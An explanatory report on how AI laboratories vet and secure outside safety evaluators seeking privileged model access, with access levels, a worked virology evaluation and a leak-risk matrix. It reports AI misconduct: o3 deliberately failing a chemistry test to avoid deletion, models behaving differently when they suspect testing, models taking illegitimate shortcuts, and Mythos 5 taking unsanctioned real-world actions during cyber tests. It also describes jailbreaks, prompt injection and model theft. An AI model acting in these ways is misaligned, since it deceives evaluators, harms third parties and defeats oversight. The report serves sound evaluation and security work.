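# Vetting and security requirements for independent safety organisations seeking privileged access to AI models

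## What privileged access is and why laboratories guard it

Laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, sell the use of those models through chat products and programming interfaces, where a customer sends a request and gets an answer. Privileged access is any access beyond that: a model with some of its safeguards switched off, a version the laboratory has not released, internal records, or a view of the calculations inside the model as it runs. Outside organisations ask for it to test how dangerous a model is or how well its developer controls it. Laboratories mostly grant it voluntarily, and they vet applicants first because the same access would be equally useful to a thief or an attacker.

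Two of the best-known applicants, or evaluators, are government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with both. Among independent research groups, METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception by models, and Transluce, a nonprofit, studies model behaviour. Irregular, a security firm, tests models' hacking ability, and Goodfire analyses what goes on inside models.

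Laboratories also bring in individuals. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of subject experts who tried their own biological scenarios on a model that would not refuse any request, then scored how much its guidance would help a novice. Some reviewers assess a laboratory's methods without running a model. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss (the learned numbers that make a model work), outside assessors reviewed the company's method for estimating worst-case misuse, because few organisations outside the large laboratories could have repeated the experiments.

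### The safeguards on a commercial model

Laboratories use several layers of protection to keep their models from giving customers harmful answers. The innermost layer is training, which teaches the model to follow instructions but decline dangerous ones. A version trained only to follow instructions is a helpful-only model, which OpenAI defines as one that answers any request, even a harmful one.

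Laboratories place filters, or classifiers, around the model to automatically check the request going in and the answer coming out. In its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI screens the written request before generation starts, screens any picture the user supplies, and checks the finished image before showing it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says on its help pages that it runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and may pass a blocked request to a less capable model. An Anthropic guide for developers distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself, so a laboratory can remove one and keep the other.

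The outermost layer covers accounts as well as single requests. OpenAI automatically scans its users' activity, reviews flagged accounts, and can revoke their access.

Removing one safeguard leaves the others in place. With the filters off, the model's own trained refusals remain. In July 2026, AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled to measure the model's underlying hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). A helpful-only model behind working filters will attempt whatever the filters let through. If the laboratory agrees to keep no record of a tester's requests, refusals and filters still operate, but the laboratory loses most of its ability to review what the tester did. OpenAI offers this "zero-data retention" where an evaluation needs it.

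If a laboratory removes all three, only the tester's own conduct limits what the model is used for. How much that matters depends on the model. Without its safeguards, the publicly available Claude Fable 5 has the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had decided in April 2026 that Mythos was too capable a hacker for general release.

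### Three levels of access

Many requests for access also include checkpoints and the raw chain of thought. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. The raw chain of thought is the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers, but ordinary customers often get only a summary.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these and other forms of access into three levels and matches each to a standard in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what that means in practice.

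| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: questions and answers, plus checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Minimal, such as the standing instructions and a list of safety measures | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Substantial, such as how the laboratory ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
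| AL3 | White-box: adds activations and gradients (the model's internal states and training signals), custom training objectives, direct access to the filters | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more access than a customer has. The evaluator can give dangerous tasks to a helpful-only version of the model with the filters off, and so estimate the most the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. AL1 does not allow the evaluator to fine-tune the model to see whether a little extra training brings out an ability that prompting did not.

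AL2 permits that experiment and also makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. AL2 also provides log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the chances that the model assigns to each successive piece of text. Their sum is the log of the probability of the whole answer, so the evaluator can directly compute the probability of any answer they think to check. AL2 does not allow evaluators to intervene in the model's internal states, for instance by suppressing whatever inside it represents "this is a test" to see how it then behaves. Charnock and colleagues' general definition of grey-box access includes observing some activations, but their list for AL2 omits them.

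AL3 allows the intervention but covers only the model and its documentation. An evaluator could read the laboratory's rules for internal use but could not check whether the company's monitors cover every internal deployment, or what staff do when one raises an alarm. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), many risks depend on such procedures as much as on the model. The paper advocates embedded assessment, in which outside staff work within the laboratory. It also argues that testing only the final checkpoint comes too late, since some of the most serious trouble can start while a laboratory is using a model internally, long before release.

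Actual access has often fallen short of this scheme. Outside evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU Code expects at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 "clearly within reach" but knew of no outside white-box test on a closed model. That has begun to change with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, with Goodfire analysing model internals. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes the arrangement look much like contract work.

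### Why evaluators want more than an ordinary account

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the more cautious view that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Black-box access works on any kind of model, shows how the system would behave in practice, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The cautious view seems right when the question is what a product will do for its customers, and the released version is then the correct thing to test.

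Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually want to know what a model could do once someone gets past its safeguards, and testing through an ordinary account can badly mislead them. When a customer asks Claude Fable 5 about virology, toxicology or molecular design, Anthropic has the weaker Claude Opus 5 answer instead. A biologist testing Fable 5 on these subjects through an ordinary account would be measuring Opus 5. The filters also catch harmless requests. Understanding AI triggered a downgrade by asking "What is protein?", and Anthropic acknowledges blocking some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous.

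Those fallbacks are visible, but Fable 5 also launched in June 2026 with a hidden safeguard that limited its effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, according to a passage of Anthropic's system card quoted by Willison (2026). Anyone measuring the model's skill at AI research that week could have recorded a low score with no sign of the cause. Anthropic made the safeguard visible after researchers complained, Fortune (2026) reported.

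All this would matter less if safeguards held, but AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* had already set out the access it needs: a helpful-only version alongside the one for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning. Testing both with and without safeguards is important because a test without them overstates what an ordinary user can get from the product, while a test with them can understate what a determined attacker can get.

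A model can also hide an ability without refusing anything. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the model o3 was given a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would face deletion. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted answers that earned a failing score. A tester who saw only the submitted answers would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and OpenAI accepts that some cases may be visible only in the chain of thought.

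Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) addresses the wider problem of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently in it than in real use. Its best evidence comes from editing o3's reasoning text midway through a task. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when passages about being in a test were removed, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when such passages were inserted. The suspicion of being tested therefore changed the model's behaviour, and an evaluator with standard black-box access cannot edit the reasoning to discover this.

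Reading the reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic found test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, and used tools that interpret activations to find unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) defends reasoning text as a useful layer of safety but acknowledges that it gives an incomplete picture of what the model computes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal readouts linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports those figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction,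 the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

This is good evidence that a model's internals contain information its outputs lack. It is weaker evidence that outsiders with white-box access would catch dangers that laboratories miss, since the activation studies are Anthropic's own and Apollo Research has an obvious interest in the kind of access it recommends. Some of the problem can also be seen without access to internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking illegitimate shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative. The method requires only control of the prompt, but it shows how a model reacts when told it is being tested. Measuring how often a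 model privately suspects an unannounced test requires tools that examine its internals.

### What the laboratory stands to lose

The most obvious danger is misuse. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. A leaked record of which tricks defeat the filters would also be valuable to an attacker.

Privileged access also exposes the laboratory's intellectual property. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, potentially even its weights. An evaluator who works for several laboratories may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

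Theft gets easier with each step from AL1 to AL3, but much of the scope for misuse is already there at AL1, which includes the helpful-only model and the ability to turn off the filters. A laboratory that ranked requests by technical depth alone would therefore approve some of the most hazardous ones with too little scrutiny.

Charnock and colleagues also list the staff time that supervision takes as a challenge. They judge that laboratories can probably contain the security risks with familiar measures, chiefly interfaces that keep the weights on the laboratory's own servers, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Their list, from January 2026, does not include harm done by the model during a test. That summer, Claude Mythos 5, running with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 AISI runs,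 according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An honest evaluator with secure laptops can still cause that kind of damage, so vetting has to cover how an applicant runs its tests as well as how it keeps secrets.

Before granting access, a laboratory has to establish who the applicants are, whether they can protect what they receive, and what they may do with it and say about it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one set of terms, for six weeks of work starting in early December 2026. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They will work on site, on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. They may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the raw chains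 of thought. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

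## Choosing an access route

Few safety questions require access as deep as Transluce's. An outside group can also apply for free use of a laboratory's public models, negotiate a pre-release test of a model, or join a programme that relaxes safeguards for vetted scientists. Security professionals have their own programmes, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and the three-tier scheme described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

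### Free use of public models

Grants of credits, which pay for use of a model through its programming interface, are the easiest form of access to get. OpenAI was taking applications to its Researcher Access Program in August 2026. Researchers in any country where the company offers its interface can ask for up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months. OpenAI especially wants applicants who are early in their careers or short of money. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and the credits can take another four weeks to arrive, so a group that misses the September round may not start until January.

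Grantees get access only to public models, with the safeguards on. OpenAI lists misuse among its suggested research topics, but its usage policies still apply to grantees. A researcher whose tests trigger a warning or a suspension has to appeal through the help centre.

Anthropic's equivalent is the External Researcher Access Program, which gives free credits for safety and alignment research. Anthropic says the programme handles too many people to include nonpublic or experimental models. Anthropic's help page *How can I access the Claude API?* still directed alignment researchers to the programme in September 2026.

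Much larger grants exist for scientists who want to use Claude in their own research. In August 2026 Anthropic offered up to $50,000 in credits per project through AI for Science. Any researcher was eligible, but Anthropic limited biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models. In late October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 partner organisations. In a related call for work on rare diseases, which closed on 2 August, Anthropic said that projects likely to run into its biology filters might be eligible for exemptions. This is a useful precedent for evaluators because it shows that Anthropic was willing to consider lifting a filter for a single project.

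Organisations can't answer some safety questions with usage credits, however many they have, because the questions are about what people do with a model. Anthropic ran a pilot in which METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each chose their own questions and analysed roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic kept only narrow rights to review the findings. The researchers never saw a raw conversation, and all the raw data stayed on Anthropic's servers.

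### Testing before release

OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, an open call from December 2024, invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to unreleased models. Applicants could propose new evaluations, or controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model could do serious harm if OpenAI added no further protection. OpenAI asked for scenarios that widely used models could not already produce. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

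Outside groups now have to negotiate for access to an unreleased model. OpenAI gives only general criteria: specialised expertise, rigorous methods and stable funding. Many small nonprofits lack stable funding. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are meant for the public or ready for production. It provides helpful-only models and non-public information when an evaluation needs them, under strict security measures.

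For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and some of its own test results. Organisations testing the model on biology and hacking ran it both with and without safeguards, and several others could read its chain of thought. In return, assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their publications for approval. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or credits, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result.

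A group with expertise but little computing power may do better to offer to review a laboratory's methods. The outside review of gpt-oss took several weeks. Assessors read the outputs of OpenAI's tests and the details of how it had trained the model to misbehave, then recommended changes. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response and published its reasons for not adopting the rest of the recommendations. The weakness of this route is that reviewers depend on the evidence the laboratory chooses to show them.

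Google DeepMind picks outside testers for their subject expertise, pays them and does not name them individually, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The testers choose their own methods, but Google DeepMind's staff rate the severity of the findings and write the reports.

### Relaxed safeguards for life scientists

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers biologists models that refuse less. It is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they apply through their account representative. Before granting access, OpenAI considers the institution's governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended use. The models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, those with both beneficial and harmful applications, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons and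 monitors for abuse. OpenAI still listed the programme in July 2026 and gave no fixed term for access.

Anthropic's newer Life Sciences Verification Program, which was accepting applications in November 2026, gives life science professionals more permissive versions of Claude, including the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A vetted biologist can therefore ask both the same questions and see some of what the public safeguards conceal.

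Both schemes exist to help people do biology, and their limits also apply to evaluators who enter through them. The answers OpenAI still blocks are the ones an evaluator studying weapons risk would most want to measure. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, whereas the external evaluators in the Future of Life Institute's record used Claude with no data retention. Retention matters to a group whose test questions lose their value once a developer has seen them.

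Access of any kind can also end without warning. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that the government had approved. Evaluators based outside the US should have a plan in case they lose a model halfway through a study.

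### What evaluators have received

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the access that eight companies had given outside evaluators, relying heavily on the companies' own survey answers. The table gives its findings for the five that reported any external testing, except for Anthropic's duration, which comes from Charnock and colleagues. The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

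| Laboratory and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access any evaluator had |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Filters off; helpful-only or base model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Filters off |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | Pre-release snapshot |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model |
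| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not reported | Helpful-only or base model |

Even OpenAI's most favoured evaluator had only 10 to 15 business days (two to three weeks), fewer than the EU Code's 20. Google DeepMind's range of 15 to 25 business days includes periods both shorter and longer than 20.

Each of these is also a separate maximum, so the evaluator who had GPT-5 for nearly three weeks may not have been the one who had the helpful-only version, and a typical evaluator may have had neither. The timing of outside testing also varied. Outside testers finished with GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely among its own staff, while xAI and Z.ai said that their outside testers finished before wide internal deployment.

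There is some reason to doubt the xAI figure. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reviewed public documents and found no company that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's survey answer contradicts this, and because the company did not name its evaluators, nobody can check the answer with them.

The public record for 2026 shows that a few established organisations had deeper access, including for AISI's tests without cyber safeguards and OpenAI's embedded assessments. A small nonprofit with no history of such work should expect less access than AISI gets and design a study it can complete in a short period.

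### Matching the route to the claim

A group should first write down a claim that a test could prove wrong, such as "The public version withholds correct answers to at least a tenth of these virology questions." A claim like "The model is dangerous in biology" is too vague to determine what access the group needs.

The next step is to find the least access that can test the claim. Starting with an ordinary account, the group should ask at each level whether the results would look different if the claim were false. The first level where they would is sufficient, and deeper access would add burden without improving the test. The group should identify this level before it compares routes by who is eligible, how long the access lasts and which safeguards stay on.

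| Claim | Least access that can test it | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can get harmful answers from the product | Ordinary account | Research credits |
| People are using the model for a harmful purpose | Aggregated usage data | Research partnership |
| The laboratory's worst-case test has a flaw | Its methods and results, without the model | Method review |
| Refusals conceal an ability | Helpful-only model, filters off, raw chain of thought | Negotiated testing |
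| A little extra training would bring out an ability | Fine-tuning | Negotiated testing, with grey-box access |
| Monitoring covers all of the company's internal use | Internal records and staff | Embedded assessment |

A small piece of information can sometimes replace a large amount of access. Charnock and colleagues note that when METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. METR did not need the full internal reports to learn this, but it had to take OpenAI's word for it.

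The length of access also affects the choice. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests. Log-probabilities can partly compensate for a short access period by reducing the number of samples needed. Extra documents help much less because evaluators have little time to read them. A group should therefore finish its questions, scripts and scoring rules on a public model before its access begins.

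### A worked example: biology behind refusals

Suppose a nonprofit with a handful of staff suspects that a released model has much more virology knowledge than its answers show. The nonprofit writes 800 questions with known, non-hazardous answers. It claims that the model's accuracy on these questions is at least ten percentage points higher without its safeguards.

If a model gets about half the questions right, a comparison of two runs of 200 questions has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which would hide the effect. With 800 questions per run, the margin falls to about five points.

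The nonprofit first runs the questions through an ordinary account, paid for with research credits. This gives a baseline, but it may not measure the model named on the account, because some questions may fall back to another model. Anthropic says that an update in August 2026 cut Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, so the model now answers many everyday health questions itself. Virology questions still go to Opus 5. If half the questions triggered the fallback, and Fable 5 would score 80% on any half of the set and Opus 5 would score 60%, the combined result would be 70%, which is neither model's score. Since the fallbacks are visible, the nonprofit can at least record which model gave each answer.

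Further work with that account cannot settle the claim, because a model can score low either because it lacks the knowledge or because its safeguards block the answers. The nonprofit needs to remove the safeguards one at a time, running the same questions first with the filters off and then on a helpful-only version. If the scores are 40% for the product as sold, 55% without filters and 78% for the helpful-only version, the filters lowered the score by 15 percentage points and the model's trained refusals lowered it by another 23. The second figure is less certain, because the helpful-only version was trained differently, which may have changed more than how often it refuses.

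If the helpful-only version also scores 40%, either it does not know the answers or it is deliberately getting them wrong, as o3 did in the chemistry test. The raw chain of thought may show which, so the request should include it. At Mythos 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens (the word fragments that models write), three runs at about 2,000 tokens per answer would cost roughly $200.

To test the claim, the nonprofit therefore needs to negotiate access to a released model, at a level no deeper than AL1. If the laboratory refuses, the nonprofit could partner with a university biology department that qualifies for one of the life science programmes. Testing through that partner can confirm the claim but cannot refute it. A 20-point rise in the score under relaxed safeguards would show that the model has knowledge that is blocked in the public version, but an unchanged score would show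 very little, because the remaining safeguards may still be blocking the rest.

The nonprofit would be asking for too much if it added fine-tuning and activations to be thorough. Fine-tuning on virology could produce a more dangerous model than the one it set out to study. To share activations, the laboratory would have to vet the group for the risk of theft as well as misuse. White-box access is rare even for established evaluators, so a newcomer who asks for it is likely to be refused, or to spend months negotiating over a test that needed a few days. Asking for an unreleased checkpoint would also be a mistake, because the claim is about a model already on sale, and OpenAI treats the outputs of non-public models as confidential, which makes the results harder to publish.

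Asking for too little access does more damage than asking for too much, because nothing alerts the nonprofit to its mistake. The deepest access that Google DeepMind reported giving removed the filters but left the trained refusals intact. With that access, the nonprofit would count each refusal as a wrong answer, and could then publish a reassuring finding that the model knows little virology. If the laboratory instead rejected a request for deeper access, the question of what the model knows would remain open.

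The nonprofit should therefore request a helpful-only version of the released model, the ability to switch the filters on and off, and the raw chain of thought, all on one fixed version for about three weeks. It should also state in advance what would lead it to ask for fine-tuning, such as a low score from the helpful-only model alongside reasoning in which the model works out the right answer and then gives a wrong one.

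## Assessing what could leak and what has leaked

A laboratory that receives a request like the nonprofit's has to judge what could leak if it agrees, and how likely a leak is. The most detailed public guide to what could leak is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a taskforce run by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It describes seven categories of risk, rates how much each kind of access contributes to them, and lists controls. Any estimate of likelihood has to be based on past leaks, and little public information exists about those.

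### Seven categories of risk

Model theft means obtaining a working copy of a model. A thief can take the weights, or can distil the model by training a new one on many of its answers. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have misused OpenAI's programming interface to distil its models through large-scale automated querying. OpenAI did not allege a break-in.

Capability reconstruction means learning enough about a laboratory's training methods, data and infrastructure to build a similar model. Hurel and colleagues give the example of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. Some reconstruction is also possible from outside the laboratory. Nicholas Carlini and other researchers have extracted part of a commercial language model.

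Model manipulation changes the model itself, for instance by poisoning its training data, planting a backdoor or fine-tuning away its safeguards. The change lasts and affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. The creator of WormGPT, a 2023 chatbot for criminals, claimed to have fine-tuned it from the open model GPT-J on data about malware.

A safety bypass does not change the model. A jailbreak works through the wording of a request, and its effect ends with the session. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found such a flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak a company's private data.

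Accidental exposure results from a mistake or a weak procedure rather than an attack. For example, Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, and the model soon became public.

Credential compromise is the theft of passwords, tokens or keys. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies connect to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large volumes of customer data.

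Access persistence is access that continues after the authorised period. Hurel and colleagues give the example of an Anthropic contractor who left a folder of working material open to anyone. This fits the category badly because it is accidental exposure, but they include it because an intruder who found the folder could have kept coming back.

Stolen credentials and lingering access make every other risk worse, because whoever holds an evaluator's login can do whatever the evaluator could. Hurel and colleagues add that the seven risks could lead to weaponisation, in which someone uses the model's abilities to do real harm, as a cybercriminal did when he used Claude to develop and sell ransomware.

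Only the LLaMA case involved outsiders whom a laboratory had approved for research. The others involved a customer, an employee, a criminal with an open model, security researchers, a software supplier and a contractor. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not specific to evaluation and that some of the threats are hypothetical. The examples show that each kind of failure is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often evaluators cause one.

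### The Access–Risk Matrix

The matrix rates eight kinds of access against the seven risks and weaponisation. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and an attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash marks a combination that Hurel and colleagues consider not applicable.

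| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
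| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections to outside systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

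Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk, and that queries and evaluation data carry the least overall. No kind of access is free of risk, and an attacker can use a low-risk kind to look for something more valuable.

The matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to a threat, not how likely a leak is or how much damage it would do. Queries get a high rating for safety bypass because people make jailbreaks by querying models, but every paying customer can do that. A laboratory should therefore look at what an evaluator could do that a customer can't, which the matrix does not show separately.

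It also has no row for a helpful-only model. An evaluator queries such a model like any other, so a request for access to one would fall in the first row, among the least risky, despite the model's potential for misuse.

The row for tools and connections has a smaller inconsistency. This kind of access includes the tokens an evaluator uses to log in, and Hurel and colleagues link it to credential compromise elsewhere in their paper, but the matrix marks that combination as not applicable.

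The ratings are based mostly on expert judgement. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and also consulted experts individually. In all, 39 people took part, and some of them later reviewed drafts. Hurel and colleagues also drew on published research and reported incidents, but they had no data on how often each threat occurs in evaluations. They call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them.

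There is little sign that Google's funding tilted the conclusions of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* towards restriction. Staff of frontier laboratories, which benefit from a list of dangers that justifies caution, took part in the workshops, but so did evaluators. The first recommendation in RUSI's web summary of the paper is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. The more serious weakness is that nobody has checked the paper's ratings against real engagements.

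### Who is responsible for the controls

Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for six of the seven risks and for weaponisation, making 21 groups. They assign eight groups to the laboratory, 13 to the laboratory and evaluator jointly, and none to the evaluator alone.

The laboratory is responsible for all the technical controls, which include restricted environments from which nobody can export data, interfaces limited to the agreed test, and credentials that expire automatically. The joint controls include screening and training staff, setting rules for storing transcripts, and closing accounts at the end. An evaluator also has to undergo a security assessment before it gets access. The joint controls can therefore involve a good deal of work for the evaluator, and the list does not specify how the two sides should divide that work or who should pay for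 it.

Model manipulation is the only risk for which Hurel and colleagues list no specific controls, although they consider the access that permits it the most dangerous. The closest control is sandboxed fine-tuning, which they list under safety bypass.

### One request for raw chain of thought

The nonprofit studying virology wanted the raw chain of thought to check whether a low-scoring model was sandbagging. The two sides should first agree on what each access level includes. Hurel and colleagues say they draw on Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access, but they place the raw chain of thought at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include chain of thought in AL1. A contract that granted "AL1 access" could leave the nonprofit without the text it needs, so the request should name the raw chain of thought.

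Raw reasoning falls under queries and outputs in the matrix. The table gives that row's ratings and the controls from Hurel and colleagues' list that would suit this request. Model manipulation does not apply, because the nonprofit cannot change the model.

| Risk | Rating | Controls for the laboratory | Joint controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Watermark outputs; block export | Review session logs; agree how to store and delete transcripts |
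| Capability reconstruction | Low | Limit the interface to the agreed test; review patterns of queries | Ban the logging of data for distillation |
| Safety bypass | High | None that fits, since those listed concern fine-tuning and training | Limit the period of access; agree how to disclose a jailbreak |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Match access to the scope of the test | Vet the nonprofit; report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
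| Accidental exposure | Low | Use tools that detect data leaving the environment | Train staff; report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Require multifactor authentication and hardware keys | Monitor for unusual activity; assess the nonprofit's security posture |
| Access persistence | Medium | Make credentials expire automatically | Write an end date into the contract; close accounts from a checklist |

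The matrix gives the same ratings to finished answers and raw reasoning, so the laboratory has to work out for itself what risks the reasoning adds. There are at least three. A competitor training a copy of the model would learn more from worked steps than from answers alone. Someone designing a jailbreak could see how the model decides whether to refuse. The reasoning of a helpful-only model may also include hazardous details that never appear in the answer, even when the question is harmless.

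Most of this exposure is avoidable. The nonprofit plans to run 800 questions on three versions of the model, which would produce 2,400 transcripts. But it needs the raw reasoning only to explain wrong answers from the helpful-only version. If that version scores 40%, it gives 480 wrong answers, and the nonprofit can do without the reasoning in the other 1,920 transcripts. That reasoning includes all the passages in which the released model considers whether to refuse, which are the most useful to a jailbreaker.

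The remaining issue is the storage of those 480 transcripts. The low rating for accidental exposure looks too lenient here, because once the nonprofit has saved and scored the transcripts, it holds evaluation results, which the matrix rates high for accidental exposure. The nonprofit should read and score the transcripts on the laboratory's servers, take away only the scores and a few approved excerpts, and lose access on a fixed date. The laboratory would then have little reason to refuse this part of the request. The helpful-only model is a bigger risk, and the laboratory should weigh it separately.

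### Leaks by researchers and vendors

The closest case to a leak by evaluators is that of LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame human error, technical error and inadequate protection, but do not identify who posted the model.

The leak of LLaMA's weights is a strong argument against giving weights to outsiders. Researchers had copies on their own machines, one leaked copy was enough to make the model available to everyone, and Meta had no way to take it back. The leak is a much weaker argument against letting an evaluator query a model on the laboratory's servers, because the evaluator never holds the weights. They can still leak transcripts, jailbreaks and confidential facts, or lose control of a login, but the laboratory can close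 the account.

Vendors have been a more frequent source of trouble for Anthropic. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that the open folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The publication found no sign of malicious use. The material would have been of some interest to a competitor, but nobody could have used it to run a model.

In the more serious case, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They did so on the day Anthropic announced that it would release the model only to selected companies, and they were still using it regularly when the story appeared on 21 April. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed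 the model's web address and got in through a contractor's environment. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, which Fortune reports helped them get access.

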